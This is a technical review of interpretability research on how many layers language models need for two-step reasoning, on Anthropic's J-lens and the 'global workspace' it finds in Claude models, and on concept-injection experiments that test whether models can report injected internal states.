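A model could skip these steps if it associated "Imagine" with Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues therefore removed every question that a model got right when the prompt left out the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or the relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They started with 82,020 questions and tested six models.

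They used Patchscopes to find where the bridge entity appears. This method copies a vector into a separate prompt that gets the model to name and describe whatever the vector represents. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector represented him. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the method first revealed the bridge entity at layer 8.9 on average at the token "Imagine", and the final answer at layer 13.5 at the last token. When the researchers blocked attention between the two tokens over seven consecutive layers, many answers changed, mostly when the block covered middle layers.

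Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong although it gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately. For these, they recorded the vector at a late layer, then ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at an earlier layer of the same token, a method called back-patching. In a 32-layer model, a vector moved from layer 20 to layer 5 has 27 layers above it instead of 12.

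| Model | Layers | Bridge entity appears, correct answers | Bridge entity appears, wrong answers | Failures repaired at "Imagine" | Failures repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
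| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The share of wrong answers that back-patching repaired ranged from 32.44 to 66.33 percent. These figures are generous, because a question counts as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and nobody would know in advance which one to use. Biran and colleagues therefore describe back-patching's potential and do not present it as a practical method.

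The layer numbers also give only moderate support to the title's claim that the first step comes too late. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two. Patchscopes found the entity in only 41 to 78 percent of cases, so the averages leave out many questions.

### Too few layers or the wrong ones

Back-patching gives a vector both more layers and different ones. Suppose "John Lennon" first appears at layer 20 of 32. Retrieving his spouse might take 15 successive layers, but only 12 remain. Or it might take just three, but the model stores the fact about his marriage in layers 8 to 11, which the vector has already passed. Moving the vector down to layer 5 solves either problem. Biran and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

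Their layer numbers make it less likely that the failures happened simply because too few layers were left. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 12 in the failures, which leaves 20 layers. In the successes, the answer followed the bridge entity by fewer than five layers on average. This comparison could be misleading if the bridge entity was readable well before later layers could use it, as happened with the digits in Python programs. But unless that delay was very long, there should have been enough layers.

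Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested the storage explanation directly in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3 8B and three other models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. All four models could recall the facts and could answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" if they reasoned in writing first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

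The order of storage is unlikely to be the only problem behind this result. If facts were scattered evenly over the layers, the first fact should be below the second about half of the time, and the model should get at least those questions right. The researchers then forced the correct order in Llama 3 8B by teaching it the marriages while training only layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces while training only layers 12 to 24, but it still performed close to chance. A second attempt, which rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, also failed.

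The same models succeeded when they had learned one of the two facts in ordinary pretraining. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. The models also succeeded when the two invented facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. So they had enough depth for two steps but lacked a learned connection between them. Balesni and colleagues leave the cause open, but one possibility is that a model learns from a few paraphrases to retrieve a new fact when a name appears in the text, but not when an earlier layer has produced the name.

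Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models take the steps in order. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. In 37 percent of the two-step questions where both entities could be read, the final answer appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. With four steps, this rose to 70 percent. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve several likely entities at once, including the final answer, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. If so, back-patching would work by strengthening an answer that early layers had already retrieved, rather than by giving the second step more layers.

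However, early appearance is weak evidence of real reasoning. Patchscopes can produce common entities such as countries from nearly uninformative vectors, although the inversion remained after the researchers filtered for this. The model may also produce the answer by association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together, or because the country is a frequent answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. Liu and colleagues checked that the model could recall each fact separately, which does not rule out such associations.

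### Two, three and four steps in newer models

Newer models can chain more facts in a single pass. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a January 2026 blog post, tested this with questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" The questions combine facts that rarely occur together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

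| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini results are a little uncertain because users cannot switch off that model's written reasoning. Replies that showed this reasoning were marked wrong, but some reasoning might have remained hidden.

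Adding the numbers 1 to 300 to the prompt after each question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-step questions from 18 to 34 percent and Opus 4's score on two-step questions from 17 to 31 percent. Repeating the question worked about as well. Under the reach rule, extra tokens in the prompt add no depth, but they give the model more positions to compute at in parallel. The number of layers alone therefore can't explain many of the original failures.

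A further test removed the need to recall facts by giving Claude Opus 4.5 tables with every possible answer to each step, so that it only had to look up one entry after another. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two- and three-step problem correctly and more than 75 percent of four-step problems. Its layers can therefore do at least four simple steps in sequence, and retrieving facts from memory seems to be the harder part. Consistent with this, Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31 to 52 percent when the questions used better-known facts.

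The ability also takes a great deal of training to emerge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared models of different designs, all trained from scratch. All of them were at least 99 percent accurate when asked directly for a person's birth year, but most stayed near random guessing when they had to find the year by way of a second person. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

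### From facts to self-report

A self-report is structured like a two-step question, with the internal state in place of John Lennon and the question about that state in place of "the spouse of". In both cases, the second step can only happen in layers above the first, so it fails if the layers that could perform it are lower down. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B could not locate a concept injected at layer 11, above the attention heads best suited to the task.

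The invented facts suggest that a lack of relevant training is another obstacle. Models had trouble connecting two pieces of information when training had not prepared them to, even with the right layers in the right order. Ordinary text does not teach a model to describe a vector that an experimenter has added to its residual stream. A model might therefore fail to report a concept no matter which layer it was injected at, and an experimenter who tried only late injections could mistake this for a lack of remaining layers.

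The analogy is also imperfect because finding John Lennon's spouse requires a stored fact, while naming an injected concept may only require turning its vector into a word, which is what late layers do best. Naming "bread" could therefore need fewer layers than answering the question about "Imagine". Noticing that the concept does not belong is a different task, because the model has to compare its state with the one the text would normally produce.

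The order of the text also differs. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has already processed "spouse" by the time it identifies the performer, so it can prepare for the second step. A question about an internal state usually comes after the state has formed, so later tokens have to retrieve the state from where it formed. In the Llama models, later tokens seldom used anything from the second half of the layers.

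Back-patching could help to separate the explanations for self-report as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, an experimenter could take a state that forms at layer 25 and insert it at layer 18, which would give the model seven more layers to process it. Inserting it at layer 12 instead would add another six layers, including layers 13 to 16, which contain the heads used to report injected concepts. Reports should improve gradually with earlier insertion if the number of layers matters, but abruptly once the state is inserted before those heads if their location matters.

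## The range of layers where a state can be put into words

A state can have many layers above it and still never affect the model's words, because it may not be in a form that those layers can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, argues that Claude models keep the things they can talk about in one particular form, which appears only in part of the stack. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that most of the human brain's processing happens in specialized systems outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read.

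People can usually put conscious information into words, so Gurnee and colleagues first looked for vectors that make Claude more likely to say particular words, then tested what else those vectors do.

### The average effect of the layers above

Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer l and token t. The final vector at t, and at every later token t′, then changes by approximately

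(∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)) δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j says how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per unit of change in the j-th number at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and averaged them over all texts, all starting tokens t and all tokens t′ from t onward. The result is one matrix per layer, J(l). The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies a vector h from layer l by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps, which are rescaling and the word-scoring matrix W:

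lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h))

Softmax is the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities.

Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, its average effect is 2. If it instead lowers the score by 3 in the second text, the average is zero. The average captures a direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider", either now or later. Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W J(l). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that this vector points in the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts.

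The logit lens is a special case. Every layer adds to the stream, so the Jacobian at the same token has the form I + D. The identity matrix I is the part of the change that travels up the stream unaltered, and D is the later layers' response to the change. The logit lens keeps I but leaves out D and all effects on later tokens.

The J-lens and the logit lens differ most in the lower and middle layers. On a question with the answer "red" and the unstated middle step "Mars", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order at successively higher layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Below 58 percent of depth, the logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, showed "red" from 38 percent onward and largely skipped the middle step. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token in most layers, but the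 best at revealing middle steps. Removing its vector for a middle step also changed the answer about twice as much as removing either other lens's vector for that step.

For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers calculated the Jacobians up to the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. They suspect the last layer mostly calibrates the prediction and carries little meaning. This would be consistent with the entropy neurons found in the last layer of other models.

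### From the J-lens to the J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to vectors that can be built from only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and the rest is its non-J-space part.

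J-lens vectors were added one at a time until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors added was about 25. Together, these vectors explained at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model computes is outside the J-space.

### Three ranges of layers

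Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100, so their layer numbers are percentages of depth. For every pair of layers, they compared how the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another. The layers fell into three blocks, which the researchers call sensory, workspace and motor. The workspace begins at about 38 percent and ends at about 92 percent. Several other measures change at nearly the same depths:

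| Measure | Sensory layers | Workspace layers | Motor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the J-lens's top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How strongly the lens favours a few words (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top word stays the same across nearby tokens | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls toward chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors cover | Small | Large | Larger still |
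| How strongly the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors, compared with random directions | About equally | Up to about 10 times | Falls |

The persistence across tokens suggests that the workspace layers hold more than a prediction of the next word. Such a prediction should change at almost every token, while a topic or a task can stay the same for a whole sentence.

The boundaries are less precise than they look in the table, because the 25 sampled layers are about four percentage points apart. The researchers also say that the sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

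All of these measures depend on the J-lens, so a defect in the lens could produce the same pattern in every row. To check the lower boundary in another way, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the vector of the country's name with a mixture of two countries:

e = (1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

They then measured where the vector h at each layer lay on the line between the pure cases:

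share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

When α is 0.6, a layer that only passes on the mixture has a share of about 0.6, while a layer that has resolved the mixture to country A has a share near 1. Across sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, the share followed α smoothly in the early layers. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α.

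This is evidence of a real change in the model near the start of the workspace, although the change is spread across layers. The range of α over which the switch happens narrowed steeply between about 21 and 42 percent of depth, so much of the settling happened in layers that count as sensory. The J-space part also settled earlier than the rest. Halfway through the layers, the J-space part of the most ambiguous inputs had settled on one country in most trials, while much of the non-J-space part was still near 0.5. The experiment does not test whether the model can report the country it has settled on.

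### Comparison with the four stages

The three ranges come from one large model and the four stages from sixteen small ones, so only relative depths can be compared. The stage boundaries are approximate.

| Relative depth | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stages in the smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 20% | Sensory | Detokenization, with feature engineering already starting |
| About 20 to 38% | Sensory | Feature engineering |
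| 38 to about 50% | Workspace | Feature engineering, with probes for word meaning at their best near the middle |
| About 50 to 90% | Workspace | Prediction ensembling, with prediction neurons densest at about 85% |
| Above about 90% | Motor | Residual sharpening, with more suppression neurons than prediction neurons |

(The 20 percent mark comes from the joining of six-token words in Llama 2 7B, and GPT-2 XL took longer.)

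The two schemes match most closely in the final layers. In both, roughly the last tenth of the layers is devoted to the next token, and other content becomes harder to find there. The lowest layers in both schemes work on the input and hold little that resembles a prediction. But the boundaries in between don't line up, because the workspace starts 38 percent of the way through the layers, in the middle of feature engineering, and continues into prediction ensembling.

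The workspace also seems to change at around 60 percent of the model's depth. From 38 to 58 percent, the J-lens shows concepts that the logit lens does not. From about 62 percent, the logit lens starts to show them too, so the vectors are approaching the format that the word-scoring matrix uses. Lad and colleagues used this as one sign of prediction ensembling, although it appeared nearer the midpoint in their models.

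The lower and upper workspace layers also do different things. In one experiment, the model read a description that implied France without naming it, such as one with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in the upper layers, at 75 to 92 percent of depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in the lower layers, at 38 to 54 percent, barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. This suggests that the lower layers held the concept in a form the model could also use to avoid the word, while the upper layers held it in a form already tied to saying the word.

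The clearest conflict is over how much new computation late layers can do. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at about 71 percent of depth, 42 at about 79 percent, and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers changed each of these numbers at one layer at a time, changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71 percent of depth, and changing 42 only at around 79 percent. So this model did a sequence of dependent steps in layers that, under the four-stage account, mainly score likely next words, and where Csordás and colleagues found little new computation in Llama 3.1 70B. Differences in size and training may explain this, and one kind of sum doesn't show how late layers work in general.

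Entering the J-space early seems to help a state get reported at a later token. MLP neurons read from J-space directions most strongly in the early workspace layers and write to them most strongly in the late ones. The attention heads that specialize in copying J-space content between tokens are mostly in the first half of the workspace. This is consistent with Llama 3.1 8B, where the heads used to report an injected concept are 40 to 50 percent of the way up the stack. A state that first enters the J-space at 80 percent of depth would have a fifth of the layers left, but it would be past most of the heads that could carry it to a later answer.

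### One concept in two formats

To compare formats at the same depth, Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into two parts. They had the model respond to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the activation just before its response, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They took the best match from 16 J-lens vectors as the J-space part, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. If the whole vector has length 10, the J-space part has a length of about 2.5 and the rest about 9.7.

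The experimenters tested both parts by swapping concepts. Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, they exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the residual stream. If the two directions are at right angles, a vector with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" ends up with 1 and 5, and everything else in it stays the same. After the swap, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

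Across fourteen categories, swapping pure J-lens vectors brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88 percent of trials. Swapping only the J-space parts of the concept vectors did so in 59 percent, and swapping only the non-J-space parts, which are larger, did so in 5 percent. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so a difference in strength does not explain the gap. The small effect of the non-J-space parts disappeared when the researchers also held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, apparently because it depended on later layers converting some of the change into the J-space format. The researchers found a similar gap when they injected concepts and asked the model what it noticed.

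J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make the model say certain words, so we should expect them to change what it says. This makes some gap likely, though it doesn't guarantee the gap's size. Tests in which the model never says the swapped word are therefore more informative. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered "8" without mentioning spiders. When the experimenters replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, it answered "6".

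They repeated the split on 90 such questions, using probes for the unstated middle step. The J-space parts changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. The non-J-space parts changed it in 28 percent, or 6 percent when the J-space amounts were held fixed. Swapping the middle step also took effect earlier than swapping the final answer, by about 17 percentage points of the model's depth, so the vector for "spider" did not simply contain some of the answer "8".

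A probe can find information in the part of a vector that the model doesn't report from. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for properties such as tense and programming language, and removed the J-space part from each probe. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, yet "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When the model was given JavaScript and told to imagine it was Python, "Python" rose in the J-lens, but the probe for Python code hardly moved. A probe can therefore clearly detect a property at a single layer while the J-space lacks it, even with many layers remaining.

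### Counting characters

When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to keep track of the number of characters to know where to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues used this count to test whether information can guide a model's output without entering the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of several lines with one of three tasks:

- *Continue the passage.* The model broke the next line at roughly the right place. No numbers appeared among the top J-lens words anywhere in the prompt.
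- *Give the length of a line.* The model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens at twenty tokens.
- *Give the first letter of that number.* The model answered "F", for "forty-six". Numbers appeared at even more tokens, although the model never wrote one.

The researchers then swapped every J-lens number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The model still broke the line in the same place, but it gave the length as "65" and the letter as "S". Across eleven passages, the intact model did all three tasks correctly in nearly every trial, and the swap again affected the answers to the two questions but not the line breaks.

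The model therefore used the count in all three tasks, but the count was in the J-space format only when the model had to state it or do something unusual with it. This is a simple case of a state that affects what a model writes without being available to report. The state's depth doesn't prevent it from becoming reportable, because changing only the question made it so.

Putting a count into words probably takes some layers. In another experiment, the model had to count silently while reading. After a line of 40 characters, the J-lens showed words such as "lines" and "length" in lower layers and "forty" in higher ones, along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that brings information into the J-space, so nobody yet knows how many layers must remain for it to work.

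The timing of the question may also matter. In a related experiment, the question came before the text. When Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. When it had to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three tokens of the same text. A question that comes after a text can't affect the text's tokens, so the model would have to convert the state into words at the tokens of the question or the answer.

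Information can also be in the J-space, and appear in the J-lens, without the model using it for its current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

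### Removing the J-space

Each swap changes only one concept, so to find out what the J-space does overall, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output its likely next token. They tested three strengths of ablation, which differed in the number of layers covered.

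The ablations left most next-word predictions in ordinary text intact. Even the strongest one barely affected scores on MMLU, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given passage. But it reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step to almost zero. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Recall of trivia did too, so the damage was not limited to tasks with several steps.

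The model's performance on GSM8K fell far less when it could reason in writing than when it had to answer directly, probably because it didn't have to hold in the J-space the results it had already written down. The pattern resembles that from layer deletion, but here the experimenters left the layers in place and removed only a small part of what they carried.

They also ablated the J-space between 38 and 54 percent of depth while three Claude models described their own experience. The models still wrote fluently, but their language became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when the models described the feelings of a person opening a letter, and to some extent when they wrote stories. The J-space seems to support language about experience in general, so the change doesn't show that the original descriptions accurately reported the models' states.

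### Concepts and layers the lens can miss

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so the J-lens has no vector for a word of several tokens, such as "blackmail" or "photosynthesis", and shows only fragments such as "black" and "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that stopped just before the word and used the model's average activation at that point to find a direction for it. On questions whose middle step was one to four tokens long, the J-lens got much worse as the number of tokens rose, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. The model may therefore be able to report some information that counts as outside the J-space, using a name several tokens long.

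Swaps can fail even for single-token concepts. When the researchers swapped one country for another, the answers to questions about capitals, languages and similar facts changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials. Swapping small numbers at normal strength failed in all 48 trials. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or its vectors for them may not match the J-lens vectors for the number words.

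In *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical W-space, the model's true workspace. The W-space might contain one vector for a dog, another for a sheepdog and others for a dog that does something or has something done to it. The J-space has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", as well as for punctuation marks. If the J-space overlaps only partly with the W-space, the measured capacity and share of variance could both be wrong.

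The lower boundary of the workspace is uncertain because the J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the stack. Either nothing there is ready to be put into words, or an average over so many later layers is too crude to find it. The experiment with mixed countries supports a real change at about 38 percent depth, but it can't rule out an earlier workspace that the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues say they chose the upper boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition of the difference between a workspace vector and a motor vector. Predictions of the next token sometimes appear in the workspace layers too.

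These uncertainties affect any estimate of remaining depth. In a model with 64 layers, a workspace from 38 to 92 percent would run from about layer 24 to layer 59. A state that enters at layer 50 would have nine workspace layers above it, plus a few motor layers that mostly compute the next token. If the true workspace started lower, or if the motor layers could still finish a report, this estimate would be too low.

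### How close is the parallel with the brain?

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, one of the outside commentaries Anthropic invited, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the result "a landmark in consciousness research". Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory, so they have expertise in the comparison but also a stake in it. They point out that Claude has no dedicated workspace neurons, because J-space directions share units with everything else, and that a single pass has no feedback loops like those that sustain a conscious thought in the brain. They suggest that successive layers could partly replace such loops, with depth substituting for time.

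Twenty-five vectors initially seemed too many, since human working memory holds three or four items by most estimates. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model lists of unrelated words and found only about six of them in the J-lens at a time across all workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. A list of animals, by contrast, brought up nearly the whole category, including animals the model had not yet read. Many of the 25 vectors therefore seem to describe the same idea.

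The other doubt was about ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed testing it with ambiguous or faint inputs. They accept that the later results with mixed countries point toward a capacity-limited system, but they are unsure whether its limits resemble the brain's.

Lindsey requires that a model register its own state, so it matters whether the J-space contains the model's confidence and its detection of its own errors. Gurnee and colleagues have one suggestive result. They told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while it copied a sentence, and the forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of these trials and "damn" in 82 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.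 But the words could be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure, and the researchers did not test which.

Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about calling the J-space a workspace. They find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but think it is less clear that these form a unified system. Vectors for arithmetic and for creative writing might influence the model's words through separate mechanisms, and the J-lens would pick up both. If so, states would not all become reportable at the same depth, and a boundary at 38 percent would be an average of many different depths.

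### Tests on open models

Anthropic released code for the J-lens along with *A global workspace in language models* (2026), its summary of the research. Neuronpedia's interactive website, *Jacobian lens*, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers found that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and work better over fewer layers.

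*J-Space* (2026) applies the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, roughly 65 to 70 percent of the way up. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This agrees with the comparison of the lenses in Claude, but the result comes from a single prompt and the test included no swap.

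*An exploration of the J-lens* also reports the three blocks of layers in Gemma 4 31B, with the first boundary at layer 25. The author argues, however, that the similarity among the early layers is an artefact. The strongest directions in these layers each add a tiny amount of probability to a huge number of tokens, most of them very rare in text. These directions dominate the similarity measure even though they barely affect what the model writes. The author expects the same problem in Anthropic's sensory block, but could not check this and describes the analysis as about 30 percent finished. The objection does not apply to the experiment with mixed countries, which measured similarity in another way.

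The smallest models give less support. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on that model, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a workspace. *JLence* rebuilds the method from scratch for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and its computed Jacobians agree with direct measurements to within 1 or 2 percent. This agreement supports the accuracy of the calculation but does not show whether these models report from the same small part of a concept vector as Claude does.

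## The steps from an altered state to a spoken report

Concept injection lets an experimenter choose the layer where a state begins and follow how the layers above process it. In the test that most later studies copy, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their networks and would do so in half the trials. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

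Lindsey used 50 random words as concepts. Each injection began just before the question and continued through the answer. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections usually didn't affect its answer, and very strong ones produced garbled text. Sometimes the concept affected the reply without the model reporting it. For example, after an "ocean" injection, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

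The best layer for injection was about two-thirds of the way up. After injections in higher layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after it had said the word. In one case, it first denied any injection, then called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters" and corrected itself. A shortage of remaining layers would explain this. The late vector could still raise the score of "amphitheaters", but the model would detect the injection only after the word was fed back in at the first layer.

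### What else changes with the injection layer

Lindsey computed each vector at the layer where it was injected, so injecting at a later layer also changes the vector. A "bread" vector from an early layer may represent little more than the token, while one from a late layer may mostly make the model more likely to say "bread". As Lindsey notes, the best layer therefore depends on both where the model represents concepts and how it processes them afterwards. A vector injected late is also close enough to the output to change the next word before any report begins. Success rates were also lower at layers before the peak about two-thirds of the way through the model, where more layers remain, so a shortage of layers can't explain the whole curve.

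Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can vary with injection depth for reasons unrelated to self-report. Hahami and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether it had detected a thought, correcting for its usual preference for "no". With the strongest injection, its apparent accuracy was 97 percent at layer 0 but fell to chance by layer 20. They then asked unrelated questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", under the same injections. The layer 0 injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22 for these questions and by 3.19 for the question about the injection. The two increases matched almost exactly across layers and strengths, so the whole effect was a general shift toward "yes".

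Lindsey had run a similar control with Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a more demanding version on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little sign of a general shift toward "yes" on plain questions with an obvious "no" answer, but more on questions worded like the experiment. At many layers, an injection made a model say that another model had received a thought about as often as it said so of itself.

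At some settings, such as layers 20 to 35 with strong injections, Qwen said yes to the question about itself clearly more often than to the control questions. Even there, it gave some absurd answers. At layer 30, it claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought in itself more often than either, so some real detection remains after these controls. But the share of false reports varies with the layer, and so does the share of coherent replies. Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, count only coherent replies. A curve of success against injection layer therefore mixes detection, false reports and coherence, and finding out how many layers a report needs requires examining the components that produce it.

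### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of these components in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They repeated Lindsey's test on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, numbered 0 to 61. Injection at layer 37 gave the highest rate of correct reports. To see what the MLPs above that layer did, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP and split its output into many features. Each feature responds to a recognizable kind of input.

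At the last token of the prompt, some features push the model strongly toward answering "No". Macar and colleagues call the 200 strongest features "gates". The most important gate, in layer 45, normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no". It is most active when there is no injection, and its activation falls when the experimenter either adds or subtracts a concept vector.

A single feature can't respond in this way to the injected vector by itself, because its activation can only rise or only fall as the vector gets stronger. Features in lower layers have to do part of the work. Suppose that one of them responds to x, the amount of the vector added, and another responds to −x, and that each lowers the gate by 2 per unit. If the gate starts at 10, then

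gate = 10 − 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, −x)

so it drops to 4 whether x is 3 or −3. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of such features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. Some respond to a topic, such as geological terms for an injection of "granite", and others to interjections or sudden transitions in informal text. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on the same gates. When they lower the gates far enough, the default "No" gives way and the model reports a thought.

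The researchers tested this account by changing activations, and one of their terms is easy to misread. Ablating a component usually means setting it to zero or to an average. Here, if F is a feature's activation after an injection, C its activation without one and w the direction that it writes to the stream, ablation adds

(C − F) w

to the MLP's output. This restores the feature's uninjected value. For a gate, that value is high, so ablating gates switches them back on and makes the model more likely to say "No". Ablating the 200 gates reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. In the other direction, giving the gates their lowered values in runs without an injection made the model report a thought in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Restoring the carriers' uninjected values roughly doubled the main gate's activation.

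In a cruder test that does not depend on the transcoders, Macar and colleagues replaced the entire MLP output of one layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. Layer 45's MLP was also the only component whose output noticeably raised detection when copied from an injected run into a run without an injection. But more than half of the detections remained after its output was replaced, so the signal can also reach the answer by other routes.

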